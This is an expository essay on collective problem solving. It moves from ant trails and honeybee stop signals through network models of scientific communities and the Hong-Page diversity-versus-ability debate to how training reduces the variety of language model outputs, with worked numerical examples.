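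The exponent describes colonies better than it describes single ants. In *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) tracked ants in an empty arena. They found that an ant turns towards the stronger scent in proportion to the difference in scent between her two sides divided by the total, which corresponds to n = 1. Simulated ants with this mild rule still formed trails and reproduced earlier results. The researchers also showed mathematically that a proportional response, combined with random variation in the ants' direction, can produce the sharper curve of the bridge formula. A group can therefore lock in even when no member reacts strongly to the others.

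### How ants get off a trail

Black garden ants, *Lasius niger*, find the shorter branch even though they should be even more prone to lock-in than Argentine ants. Lanan and colleagues give k = 6 and n = 2 for black garden ants, so after 100 crossings on A the next ant takes it with probability 0.997. But according to Bonabeau and colleagues, an ant halfway along the long branch often notices that it is walking almost at right angles to the way it wants to go, and turns round. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) compared models with experiments and found that these U-turns did much more to select the short path than trail-laying in both directions.

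A sense of direction helps ants with detours, but it doesn't help them leave a poor food source for a better one. *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* (Grüter, Schürch and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier experiment in which colonies of the same species failed to move from a weak feeder to a richer one that appeared later. An ant at the weak feeder has no evidence that a better one exists.

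Grüter and colleagues tested whether crowding could supply such evidence. They gave six ant colonies a feeder at one end of a T-shaped path, and 15 minutes later added a second at the other end with the same syrup but three times as many drinking holes. When the first feeder had one hole, with room for about eight ants, most foragers had moved to the new feeder within ten minutes on average. When the first feeder had nine holes and the second had 27, most foragers stayed where they were.

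The old trail cannot have faded in ten minutes, because this species' pheromone lasts for at least 40 minutes. Most of the ants that moved had failed to get a drink. Such ants were about 3.2 times as likely as fed ants to walk on towards the other feeder. In a simulation, the colony switched even when pheromone never evaporated, but it did not switch when the feeders were about two metres apart, because hungry ants wandering at random rarely reached the second one.

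The colonies that stayed may not have lost much, since nine holes had room for about 72 ants. The experiment is good evidence that an ant's own failure can lead her to leave a trail. It did not test whether ants would leave an adequate feeder for an excellent one, which is harder and which the colonies in the earlier work failed to do.

### Useful noise

In *Noise improves collective decision-making by ants in dynamic environments*, Dussutour, Beekman and colleagues (2009) found that colonies of the big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, could choose the better of two food sources even as conditions changed. They built a mathematical model that fitted the data, in which this success depended partly on noise, or randomness in the ants' behaviour.

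A much simpler calculation shows how this can work. Suppose all the ants are on A, pheromone lasts for only one round of trips, and k is negligible. Then B opens, and its food is so good that ants returning from it lay three times as much pheromone as ants returning from A. If all the ants follow the trail, none finds B. But if one ant in ten ignores the trail in each round and picks a branch at random, 5% of the ants reach B in the first round. With n = 2, the share on B in successive rounds is then 5%, 7%, 10%, 13%, 21%, 39% and 76%, so most of the colony has switched to B by the seventh round.

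If ants from B lay only twice as much pheromone, the share stalls at 7%. It rises past that if one ant in five ignores the trail, but then 10% of the ants are always walking to the wrong branch at random. The colony therefore bears the drawback of flexibility all the time but benefits only when conditions shift. *Optimal information transfer and stochastic resonance in collective decision making* (Meyer, 2017) shows that, for a general class of such models, the best level of noise depends on how fast the environment changes.

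This kind of exploration does not need different types of ant, such as scouts and recruits, because the same ant could ignore the trail on one trip and follow it on the next. *The role of noise in self-organized decision making* reports a similar benefit in a model of a slime mould, which has no separate members, and argues that the effect comes from general mathematical properties of such systems.

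The evidence that noise keeps real colonies flexible is less direct. The experiments showed that big-headed ants follow changes, and the model showed that noise could explain this. Grüter and colleagues say this species may instead be flexible because it uses two pheromones, and that the mechanism needs more study. Flexible species may also be unusual. Dussutour and Nicolis (2013) write in *Flexibility in collective decision-making by ant colonies* that trail recruitment often locks groups into poor choices when the environment changes.

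### Honeybees that call one another off

Honeybees can reduce recruitment to a flower patch with stop signals, brief vibrations that make a dancing bee pause. A forager that meets a predator at a patch, or finds the patch getting worse, returns home and gives these signals to bees dancing to recruit others there (Bell, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021, *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size*). One signal seldom ends a dance, but many together reduce recruitment. When Bell and colleagues played artificial stop signals next to dancers, the dances shortened more in large colonies than in small ones. This is weak evidence that colony size affects how bees respond, because the effect appeared when the researchers set the line between small and large colonies at 1,200 visible bees, but not at 1,000 or 1,500.

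Bidari, Peleg and Kilpatrick (2019), in *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments*, modelled what such signals might do for a colony whose food keeps changing. Their bees are either committed to a feeder or uncommitted. With one feeder and no signals to stop, the fraction u of bees that are foraging changes at the rate

(1 − u)(α + βu) − γu.

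Here α is the quality of the food, β is the strength of recruitment, and γ is the rate at which bees abandon the feeder on their own. The first part describes uncommitted bees joining, either because they found the food themselves or because a forager recruited them. The second part describes foragers leaving.

When the feeder runs dry, α drops to 0. If recruitment (β) is weaker than abandonment (γ), all the bees eventually leave. If it is stronger, the fraction of bees visiting the feeder settles at 1 − γ/β. With β = 2 and γ = 1, half the colony keeps visiting an empty feeder, because the bees there recruit replacements as fast as others give up. Real bees dance less for poor food, so they would not get stuck this badly. But the model shows that a colony can get stuck even without the sharp preferences of the ant formula, as long as its bees recruit faster than they quit.

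The best strategy for a single feeder that switched on and off involved no recruitment. This result depends on the assumption that any uncommitted bee can find the feeder and judge it for herself. Recruitment would be more useful if food were hard to find.

Bidari and colleagues then gave the colony two feeders, one twice as good as the other, which swapped qualities at regular intervals. They compared four ways foragers might influence one another, tuning each to bring in as much food as possible.

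| Form of inhibition | What happens when two foragers meet | Performance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct switching | A bee from the better feeder converts a bee from the poorer one | Best in most environments |
| Self-inhibition | One of two bees from the same feeder stops foraging | Sometimes slightly better than direct switching when swaps are fast |
| Discriminate stop signals | One of two bees from different feeders stops foraging | Close to the best when swaps are slow, but strong signals can cause lock-in |
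| Indiscriminate stop signals | One of any two foragers stops | Clearly the worst when swaps are slow |

Discriminate stop signals can cause lock-in because they favour the larger group. If 90 bees use the old feeder and 10 use the new one, each bee from the new feeder meets nine times as many opponents as each bee from the old one. The minority may therefore lose members faster than it gains them, even if the new feeder has better food. Random fluctuations might free a real colony from this lock-in, as they do in ants.

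Making bees abandon feeders more often helps the colony react, but it also leaves more bees uncommitted and fewer at the good feeder. Direct switching largely avoids this problem because a converted bee goes straight to the other feeder.

The comparison favors direct switching, though, because conversions in the model go from the poorer feeder to the better one, which assumes that the bees can tell which is better. Scouts choosing a nest site do occasionally switch their dances directly, but this seems to be rare, and no one has reported self-inhibition in foraging honeybees. The model is more useful as a warning about a signal that real bees do use, which inhibits bees that favor a different option. This opposition helps a swarm settle on one nest site, but if it is strong enough, it can also keep a colony at the wrong feeder.

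### Researchers who agree too soon

Scientists share results to converge on good theories, but they can also converge too early. Zollman (2007) studied this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, using a model that two economists had first suggested. Each scientist chooses between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that might be better or worse. This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, where a player can learn what a machine pays only by playing it. Scientists in the model always use the method that currently seems better, never trying one just to learn about it, and they see the results of the colleagues they are linked to.

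The following run uses invented numbers small enough to work through by hand. The established method works 50% of the time. The new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, and the true rate is 60%. Ada puts the chance that the new method is better at 0.40, Ben at 0.55, Cora at 0.60 and Dev at 0.70. Ada therefore sticks with the established method, while the other three each try the new one ten times.

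They are unlucky. Ben and Cora have four successes each and Dev has five, for a total of 13 in 30, where 18 would be typical. A total this low happens about one time in twenty. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the new method is better are multiplied by 1.5 (0.6/0.4) after each success and divided by 1.5 after each failure. The 17 failures outnumber the 13 successes by four, so the odds fall by a factor of 1.5^4, or about 5.

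If all four see every result, Dev's confidence drops from 0.70 to 0.32, and everyone else's is even lower. They all go back to the established method. Its results give them no evidence about the new one, so their beliefs never change again and they never adopt the better method.

Now suppose they sit in a ring, where Ada and Cora are each linked to Ben and Dev. Dev does not see Ben's poor results. He knows of nine successes in 20 trials, so his confidence falls only to 0.51 and he keeps using the new method. From then on, the new method succeeds at its expected rate of six in every ten trials.

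| Confidence in the new method | Ada | Ben | Cora | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| After round 1, everyone linked | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| After round 1, ring | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| After round 3, ring | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| After round 4, ring | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

For two rounds, Dev is the only one testing the new method. Ada and Cora return to it because of his results, and Ben then returns because of theirs.

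A ring can fail too, if Dev has another bad round. When the first results are good, the fully linked group reaches the right answer sooner. Zollman found a trade-off between speed and reliability in many simulations. Some communities were more reliable when their members knew less about one another's results.

The ring avoided getting stuck because its members disagreed long enough for better evidence to arrive. Philosophers of science call this transient diversity. Stubborn initial beliefs can also provide it, since a scientist who starts out almost certain about a method won't abandon it after a few bad results. But a community with both stubborn members and few links may never agree, leaving some members using the worse method.

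### Problems with many peaks

Zollman's scientists go wrong because they get misleading results by chance. Groups can also get stuck when every result is accurate, if the problem is rugged. A rugged problem has many solutions that no small change can improve, even though much better ones exist. For example, changing any one ingredient in a recipe might spoil it, while changing three together would make a better dish.

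Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated 100 searchers on such problems. In each round, a searcher copied the best solution among those it was linked to if that solution beat its own. Otherwise it tried a small change to its own solution and kept any improvement. Populations in which everyone was linked to everyone did better at first because good solutions spread at once. But then all the searchers were working from the same solution, and when small changes stopped improving it, they had no other solutions to build on. Populations with slower networks kept improving for longer and ended up with better solutions, though they had no such advantage on simple problems with a single peak.

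How searchers copy each other matters, in addition to how they are connected. Wu, in *Better than Best*, found in simulations that a group can do better if its members copy a randomly chosen solution that improves on their own, instead of always copying the best. Members who copy still improve, but they do not all adopt the same solution. Huang, in *Landscapes and Bandits*, argues that rugged problems and bandit problems fit into a single framework, which would help explain why the same remedy works for both.

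### How narrow is the effect?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) tested Zollman's kind of model with a wider range of settings. Sparse networks had an advantage only when learning was hard, with few scientists, little data in each round and two methods of almost equal quality. In the other settings, nearly every community found the better method whatever its network, and dense networks found it faster.

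With ten trials each, the four scientists had about a one in twenty chance of getting pooled results that would make them all give up after the first round. With 100 trials each, that chance falls to about one in 10,000, and hiding results from one another would only delay them. Rosenstock and colleagues add that a real community rarely knows which of these situations it is in, so it cannot use the model to decide how many links to have. They consider the benefit of transient diversity the more robust finding.

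Mason and Watts (2012) tested this with people in *Collaborative learning in networks*. In 256 online sessions, groups of 16 players searched a map for the best place to drill for oil, and each player could see where a few others had drilled and what they had earned. Groups did better in efficient networks, where information needed fewer steps to reach everyone, even though the map had features that should have favoured slow networks, including a main peak that was hard to find. Mason and Watts attribute this result to the players' decisions about when to copy and when to explore, which the network influenced. Lazer and Friedman's searchers, by contrast, copied a better solution whenever they saw one.

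Mason and Watts's result seriously challenges any general rule that groups should share less, but it does not refute Lazer and Friedman's simulations. Every player had the same small number of neighbours, so Mason and Watts never tested a group in which everybody saw everything. The games also lasted only 15 rounds, and the fast networks were ahead early on in the simulations too.

### When does slower sharing help?

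Slower sharing is most likely to help when members readily drop their own approach for one that looks better, and when either early results can mislead the whole group at once or the problem has many local optima. It also takes time, so an operator who wants an answer by this evening may do better with a fast network, even if a slow one would have found something better next week. The links must still be good enough for a discovery to spread eventually, or the group spends effort on exploration that benefits only one member.

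Slow communication is much less certain to help when conditions change. The methods in Zollman's model and the peaks in Lazer and Friedman's stay the same throughout, so slow networks help there by preventing a premature choice at the outset. Once Ada, Ben, Cora and Dev have all adopted the new method, their ring no longer protects them.

Suppose the new method gets worse and now works only 40% of the time. They will find out because they are using it, but slowly, since the model gives old results the same weight as recent ones. Working alone, Dev would typically need 20 bad rounds to undo the confidence he had built up in 20 good ones. More sharing would now help, because each of them would see more of the failures. Giving less weight to old results would also help, much as pheromone evaporates.

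If instead the established method improves to working 80% of the time, none of them will notice, whatever their network, because nobody is using it any more. The ants on the double bridge have the same problem when the short branch opens late. Their old route still works as well as before, and only an ant that leaves it can discover the new one. The firm's fifty agents would see at once that their method for collecting prices had stopped working. But if a shop began to offer a faster source of prices while the old method still worked, they would not find out unless one of them was still trying other methods.

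## Can a diverse group outperform a group of its best members?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe a model in which picking the best individuals does not produce the best team. The model varies how the members search, rather than who sees whose results, as models of communication networks do. Picking the best individuals does work for a relay race, where a coach should choose the fastest runners, and Mayo-Wilson notes that many people conclude from such cases that it works for any team. An operator with room for fifty agents might follow the same rule by testing several hundred and keeping the fifty with the highest scores.

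### The ring and the relay

Each possible solution in the model is a position on a ring, and each position has a value. An agent's heuristic is an ordered list of step sizes. The agent looks ahead by the first step size and moves there only if the value is higher. It then tries the next step size from its current position, and keeps cycling through the list until none of its steps leads to a higher value. Its score is the average value at which it stops, over all starting positions.

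The agents in a group take turns searching. One agent searches until it cannot improve its solution, and the next starts from that position. After the last agent's turn, the first tries again. The group stops when no member can find an improvement.

A ring of eight positions is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose each agent has two different step sizes chosen from 1, 2 and 3, so there are six possible agents. The table shows the values that three of them reach.

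| Starting position | Value there | Agent (1, 2) reaches | Agent (2, 1) reaches | Agent (3, 2) reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 30 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| 7 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 54 | 90 | 90 | 80 |

From position 1, agent (1, 2) looks one step ahead, finds a value of 50 and moves. Position 4, two steps further on, is worth 80, so the agent moves again. Positions 5 and 6 are worth less, so it stops.

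Agents (1, 2) and (2, 1) are the best of the six, and (3, 2) ties for last place. But a relay of the two best agents still scores only 90. When (1, 2) gets stuck at position 4, (2, 1) checks the same two positions in the opposite order and gets stuck too. If (3, 2) takes over instead, it looks three steps ahead and moves to position 7, worth 90. (3, 2) gets stuck there, but (1, 2) can then move one step to position 8, worth 100. Together, (1, 2) and (3, 2) reach 100 from every start.

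Starting from position 1, (1, 2) alone reaches 80 and (3, 2) alone reaches 90. An operator who ran them separately and kept the better result would get 90, less than the relay achieves. In *Making the Difference*, Page calls this extra gain superadditivity and distinguishes it from a portfolio effect, in which a group gains only because it has several separate chances.

Six agents can form 15 pairs, and 12 of these pairs reach 100 from every start. In the other three pairs, both agents have the same two step sizes. The two best agents form one of these three pairs.

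### The simulations

Hong and Page used a ring of 2,000 positions with random values between 0 and 100. Each agent had three different step sizes of up to 12, which allows 1,320 agents. In a typical run, the ten best agents averaged 87.1 individually and ten randomly chosen agents averaged 85.6. As groups, the ten best scored 93.2 and the random ten scored 94.7. The averages over 50 trials were as follows.

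| Group size and largest step | Best agents | Random agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 1.97 |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 0.94 |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 2.56 |

The random group's advantage was smaller in groups of 20 agents than in groups of 10, because the 20 best agents were less alike than the 10 best. The advantage was larger when there were more kinds of agent to draw from.

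The result is reliable within this model. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated the comparison with groups of nine on 1,000 random rings, and the random group won on 97.6% of them. In slides from 2011, Page wrote that the diverse group almost always wins "by a substantial margin". The "almost always" is fair, but the margin is only about two points out of 100. Still, the random ten closed about a quarter of the gap between the best agents' score of 92.56 and the maximum of 100.

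The random group also sacrificed very little ability for its diversity. In the typical run, the best of all 1,320 agents scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3. An operator who chose a much weaker AI agent over a strong one for the sake of diversity would give up more ability than that.

The random groups win because their members have more step sizes between them. A relay stops only where no member's step leads higher, so the order of an agent's steps makes no difference to where the relay can get stuck. If a group has m different step sizes, it gets stuck at positions that beat m others, and the average value of such a position on a random ring is about

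100 × (m + 1)/(m + 2).

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) reran the simulation with steps of up to 20 and listed the members of two groups, the ten best agents and ten random ones. The best agents had ten different step sizes between them, while the random agents had 19. The formula gives 91.7 for the best agents and 95.2 for the random ones. The simulated averages are somewhat higher, partly because more starting positions lead to the higher stopping places.

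Hong and Page instead measured diversity as the share of places where two agents' lists differ. By this measure, agents (1, 2) and (2, 1) are as different as possible because their lists differ in both places, but they get stuck at the same positions. Agents (1, 2) and (3, 2) are only half as different, although together they always reach the top.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which replaces the ring with any finite set of solutions. A function V gives each solution a value between 0 and 1, and only one solution, x*, has the value 1. An agent is a function φ that takes a starting solution x to φ(x), the solution at which the agent stops. The theorem needs these assumptions:

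- No agent makes a solution worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) for every x.
- A second turn by the same agent changes nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
- The problem is difficult: every agent fails to reach x* from at least one start.
- The agents are diverse: for every solution except x*, at least one agent moves away from it.
- One agent has a higher average score than all the others.
- All agents face the same distribution of starting solutions, and every solution has some chance of being the start.
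- A group stops only at a solution where every member is stuck.
- Group members come from independent random draws in which every agent has some chance, so the same agent can turn up many times.
- No two solutions have the same value. Hong and Page did not state this assumption, and Thompson showed that the theorem is false without it.

Then, by the theorem, there are with probability 1 numbers N₁ < N such that N₁ randomly drawn agents together outperform the N₁ best agents from a separate draw of N.

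The proof first shows that a large random group is almost certain to reach x*. Let m be the chance of drawing the rarest agent. At least one agent can improve on any other solution, so a single draw misses every such agent with probability at most 1 − m. The chance that n draws all miss is at most (1 − m)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

The next step of the proof concerns the group of the N₁ best agents. If N is large enough, the N draws include the single best agent more than N₁ times, so every member of this group is a copy of it. Running the same agent again changes nothing, so the copies together score no more than one of them would alone. Since every agent fails from at least one starting point, this group scores lower than the random group.

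Thompson illustrates this with a die whose six faces stand for six agents, of which agent 1 is the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every face, so the random group contains all six agents. Ten thousand throws will include agent 1 well over fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of agent 1. The theorem therefore compares all six agents with one of the six. Thompson considers it trivial because it already assumes that all the agents together succeed and that the best agent alone sometimes does not.

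Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, makes the same point by proving a version without copies or random draws. In this version, all the agents work in one group. None of them can make a solution worse, and at least one can improve on any solution except x*, so the group reaches x* from every start, while the best agent does not. Romaniega adds that under these assumptions a large enough random group always finds the perfect solution and always agrees on it, which few real groups do.

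This matters because Hong and Page introduced their work with an organisation that has tested 1,000 applicants and must choose between 20 with top scores and 20 picked at random, but the theorem does not compare those two groups. The top 20 would be different people who might get stuck in different places, and the random 20 might not include the person who can make the next improvement. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) argues that inaccurate informal statements of the theorem have also misled some of its critics.

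### Where critics and defenders disagree

Thompson's counterexample has four solutions, a, b, c and d, worth 1, 2, 2 and 3. Every solution except d has an agent that moves away from it. Some agents move from b to c and others from c to b, but none moves from either to d, and the three agents together do no better than the best one alone. Kuehn (2017) replied that a tie-breaking rule is enough to repair the theorem. Romaniega objects that such a rule would not help any agent find d, because it only chooses between b and c.

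Both are right. If b ranks above c, an agent that moves from b to c makes the solution worse, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The rule therefore makes the theorem hold by excluding Thompson's agents, who are still stuck. The repaired theorem applies only to groups in which some agent can always make a real improvement. *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces* (2012) shows that without that guarantee, a team of any size may fail if its agents are not creative enough.

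The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption that there is a single best agent. Romaniega constructs a case in which two agents tie for the highest score but get stuck at different solutions. Together they always reach the best solution, x*, so no group can beat them. The theorem's group of best agents lacks this diversity because its members are all copies of one agent.

Romaniega also argues that the random group wins because it contains the best agent, but Romaniega's example does not show this. The example has four solutions, worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The best agent averages 3/4, and two weaker agents average 11/16 each. One weaker agent can turn the 1/4 solution into the 1/2 one, and the other can turn the 1/2 solution into the 3/4 one. In a relay, these two average 13/16, so they beat the best agent without its help.

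The theorem cannot explain the simulations. On a ring of 2,000 positions with steps of up to 20, every agent gets stuck at the second-highest position unless the highest is within the next 20 positions, and the chance of that is about 1%. Thompson points out that this violates the theorem's assumption that some agent can always move on from any position below the highest. The top ten in the simulations are also different agents, whereas the theorem uses ten copies of one agent. Grim and colleagues treat the simulations as the main evidence that diversity can beat ability.

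Thompson's main objection to the simulations is that they show the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Computer scientists have long used randomness to improve algorithms. If diversity explained the results, a group with the highest possible diversity should do even better than a random one. Thompson built several such groups of ten, and all did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

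Singer (2019) defended the original explanation against this objection, and Grim and colleagues report that some diverse groups regularly outperform random ones. The disagreement is about how to measure diversity. Thompson used Hong and Page's measure, which gives a perfect score to the ten agents (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2), because no two of them have the same number in the same place. Yet they have only ten step sizes between them. If steps can be as large as 12, the four agents (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6), (7, 8, 9) and (10, 11, 12) have all 12 step sizes, so no group of any size has fewer places to get stuck. Ten random agents have 11.3 of the 12 on average. Randomness helps here because it is an easy way to get different steps, but choosing the steps deliberately works better.

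All these relays depend on the assumption that no agent makes a solution worse. Romaniega shows how fragile this assumption is with a theorem called "ability trumps diversity". In the able group, no member makes a solution worse, and for most solutions only one member can make progress. In the diverse group, many members can make progress, but one agent makes one solution worse. When another agent reverses that change, the group disagrees and stops. The diverse group therefore sometimes fails to reach x*, which the able group always reaches.

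This shows that one harmful contribution can cancel the benefit of many different approaches if the group has no way to reject it. It does not show that only ability matters, because the able group still includes someone who can improve each imperfect solution, which is the diversity that Hong and Page required. In the ring, every agent can read the exact value of a position, so bad suggestions are harmless. *When Agents Disagree* notes that Hong and Page never specify what makes a group good at combining its members' work. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), mixing language models usually improved a group's average gain but made the group worse at preserving the best answer that a member had started with.

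### When the best agents win

On a random ring, the value of each position is independent of the value of the next. Grim and colleagues argue that this makes "best" a misleading word. On one of their rings, all nine of the best agents had the step sizes 4 and 12, but on the next two rings, none of the best agents had either. Over 100 rings, the 12 step sizes were about equally common among the best agents. The best agents on a ring are therefore mostly the ones whose step sizes happen to fit it, and they have no advantage on other rings.

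Expertise normally carries over to similar problems. Someone who can judge the fuel efficiency of one year's cars should be able to judge the next year's, but the original model would represent those two questions as unrelated random rings. *Diversity and Democracy* (Holman, Berger and colleagues, 2018) likewise warns against treating the model's best-performing agents as experts.

Grim and colleagues therefore made the rings smoother, so that nearby positions had similar values. Some agents now did consistently well on rings of the same smoothness, and groups of these experts typically beat more diverse groups. The outcome also depended on how the members worked together and how many heuristics were available. A larger pool of heuristics favoured the diverse groups again.

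An operator can check which situation applies by testing the agents on two sets of tasks before choosing among them. If the same agents come top on both, the scores reflect an ability that carries over, and selecting on them makes more sense. If the ranking changes a lot, the top fifty may just be the agents that suited the first set, and the operator loses little by choosing for variety.

The relay may not be the best way to combine different agents. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) tested chains of solvers, each building on the previous solution, against groups that kept the best result from members working separately. In the simulations and experiments, the better method depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem.

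These results depend too much on the set-up to give a general rule for how much ability a group can trade for diversity. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the ring model and a related one that uses strings of binary digits. They conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that neither model reliably shows when. Duijf, in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, adds that researchers have rarely studied the question in radically different kinds of model. For human groups, too, *Diversity discovers better problems, not just better solutions* (NOMIS Foundation, 2021) acknowledges that researchers have struggled to show that diverse groups reliably find better solutions.

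The ring does establish that choosing the best individuals does not always produce the best group. Mayo-Wilson draws this limited conclusion, which holds despite all the criticism of the theorem because one working example is enough to support it.

### Averaging different estimates

Agents that estimate a quantity can average their estimates instead of working in relay. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) cites evidence that diversity matters more than individual ability in such tasks, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems.

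People often support the first claim with an identity known as the diversity prediction theorem. Suppose n agents give estimates s₁ to sₙ of a quantity whose true value is θ, and let c be the mean of their estimates. Then

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)².

In words, the squared error of the group's mean equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates.

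To prove it, split each agent's error into its distance from the group's mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ).

Squaring both sides gives

(sᵢ − θ)² = (sᵢ − c)² + 2(sᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)².

Averaging over all the agents eliminates the middle term, because the distances sᵢ − c add up to zero and c − θ is the same for every agent. Moving the variance to the other side gives the identity.

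For example, if three agents estimate 10, 14 and 24 when the truth is 15, their mean is 16 and the group's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 25, 1 and 81, which average 35.67. The squared distances from the mean are 36, 4 and 64, which average 34.67. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the group's squared error, 35.67 − 34.67 = 1.

The variance can't be negative, so the group's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. But the identity doesn't guarantee that the group will beat its best member. In this example, the agent that said 14 has a squared error of 1, the same as the group's, so three copies of that agent would have done just as well as the varied group.

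The identity also does not imply that adding diversity will reduce the error, because changing an estimate changes the members' average error as well as the variance. The table shows what happens when only the third estimate changes.

| Estimates | Mean | Average squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 21 | 15 | 20.67 | 20.67 | 0 |
| 10, 14, 24 | 16 | 35.67 | 34.67 | 1 |
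| 10, 14, 30 | 18 | 83.67 | 74.67 | 9 |

Variance and the group's error both rise from row to row. Romaniega gives a case in which the variance more than triples and the squared error grows more than fortyfold. Romaniega also criticises a lecture in which Page said that crowds get things badly wrong when their members think alike and are all mistaken. A varied crowd can also be badly wrong if its members' errors are large enough. But as Romaniega acknowledges, Page has written elsewhere that choosing the most varied group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

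More variance is sure to help only if the members' average error stays the same. This can happen when equally accurate agents err in different directions, so their mistakes cancel. An agent that guesses wildly adds variance too, but it generally adds at least as much to the average error.

### Copies of one very able agent

The assumption about copies fits some software well, although critics find it absurd for people. Thompson remarks that ten copies of a single algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, while ten people would probably divide the walls between them. If AI agents have the same model, prompt, tools and input, and generate text without randomness, then fifty of them in a relay are no better than one. Fifty copies of an estimator are also no better than one, because their estimates are identical and the average has the same error as each copy.

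Most agents involve some randomness, but whether it helps depends on what it changes. On the small ring, copies of (1, 2) that sometimes try their steps in the opposite order still get stuck at position 4. But if each copy has an independent 0.1 chance of trying a step of 3 when its turn comes, the probability that all fifty miss the way out is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Many copies of an able agent can therefore substitute for a different agent, but only if each has a real chance of making the move that the usual approach lacks.

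When extra copies of an agent add nothing, the group loses nothing by replacing one of the fifty with a weaker but different agent. The group benefits if the new agent can improve a solution that the others cannot, and if the group can recognise the improvement and ignore the new agent's mistakes. When copies can divide the work, as Carlini's agents did at first, the replacement does some harm because a weaker agent would do its share less well.

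None of these models covers a problem that changes during the search. The values on the ring stay fixed, and the group stops for good once it gets stuck. To illustrate what might happen if the values did change, suppose (1, 2) and (3, 2) have reached position 8, worth 100, and its value then drops to 20. They start moving again and reach position 7, which now has the highest value, 90. The two most able agents, (1, 2) and (2, 1), would get only as far as position 4, worth 80.

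But suppose position 8 keeps its value while position 4 rises from 80 to 150. From position 8, the agents can see only positions 1, 2 and 3. These are all worth less than 100, so both pairs stay where they are.

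## Do agents built on the same model act alike without any contact?

Whether copies of one agent can replace a varied group depends on how their model distributes probability over possible answers. Copies that never see one another's work are in effect repeated samples from that distribution, so researchers can study them by giving one model the same task many times.

### How training narrows a model's choices

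A language model writes a text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next option, and a decoding rule picks one. Pre-training adjusts these probabilities to predict a huge body of existing text. If 70 of 100 writers continue a sentence one way and 30 another, the best prediction gives those continuations probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. Pre-training therefore preserves the variety of the text, but it also makes common approaches more likely than rare ones.

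Next, developers usually train the model to imitate demonstrations of good answers. The penalty for each demonstration is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the demonstrated answer. Suppose a task has three equally good answers and the data contain only the first. The penalty is lowest when p is 1, which gives the other two a probability of 0. If the data contained all three equally often, the average penalty would be lowest when each had a probability of one third.

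In preference training, raters or another model compare pairs of answers, and the developers raise the probability of the preferred one. A common form also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the standard theory, training to the optimum multiplies the model's odds of giving answer A over answer B by the raters' odds of preferring A, raised to the power 1/β. If 60% of raters prefer A, their odds are 1.5, and with β at 0.1 the multiplier is 1.5^10, or about 58. A model that began by giving the two answers equally often would end up giving A about 98% of the time.

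In reward optimisation, the model produces its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that a checker scores well. A model that uses two correct methods 70% and 30% of the time earns the same reward as one that always uses the first, so the reward does not help preserve the second. In the simplest version, training also pushes the model towards each answer in proportion to how often it already gives that answer, so the more common method's share grows.

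In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how these later stages changed the variety of answers from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 kinds of task and compared the answers' meanings using embeddings. The table gives each change as a percentage of the pre-trained model's variety.

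| Training route | Imitation | Preference training | Reward optimisation | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think" (long reasoning) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| "Instruct" (direct answers) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reward optimisation only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

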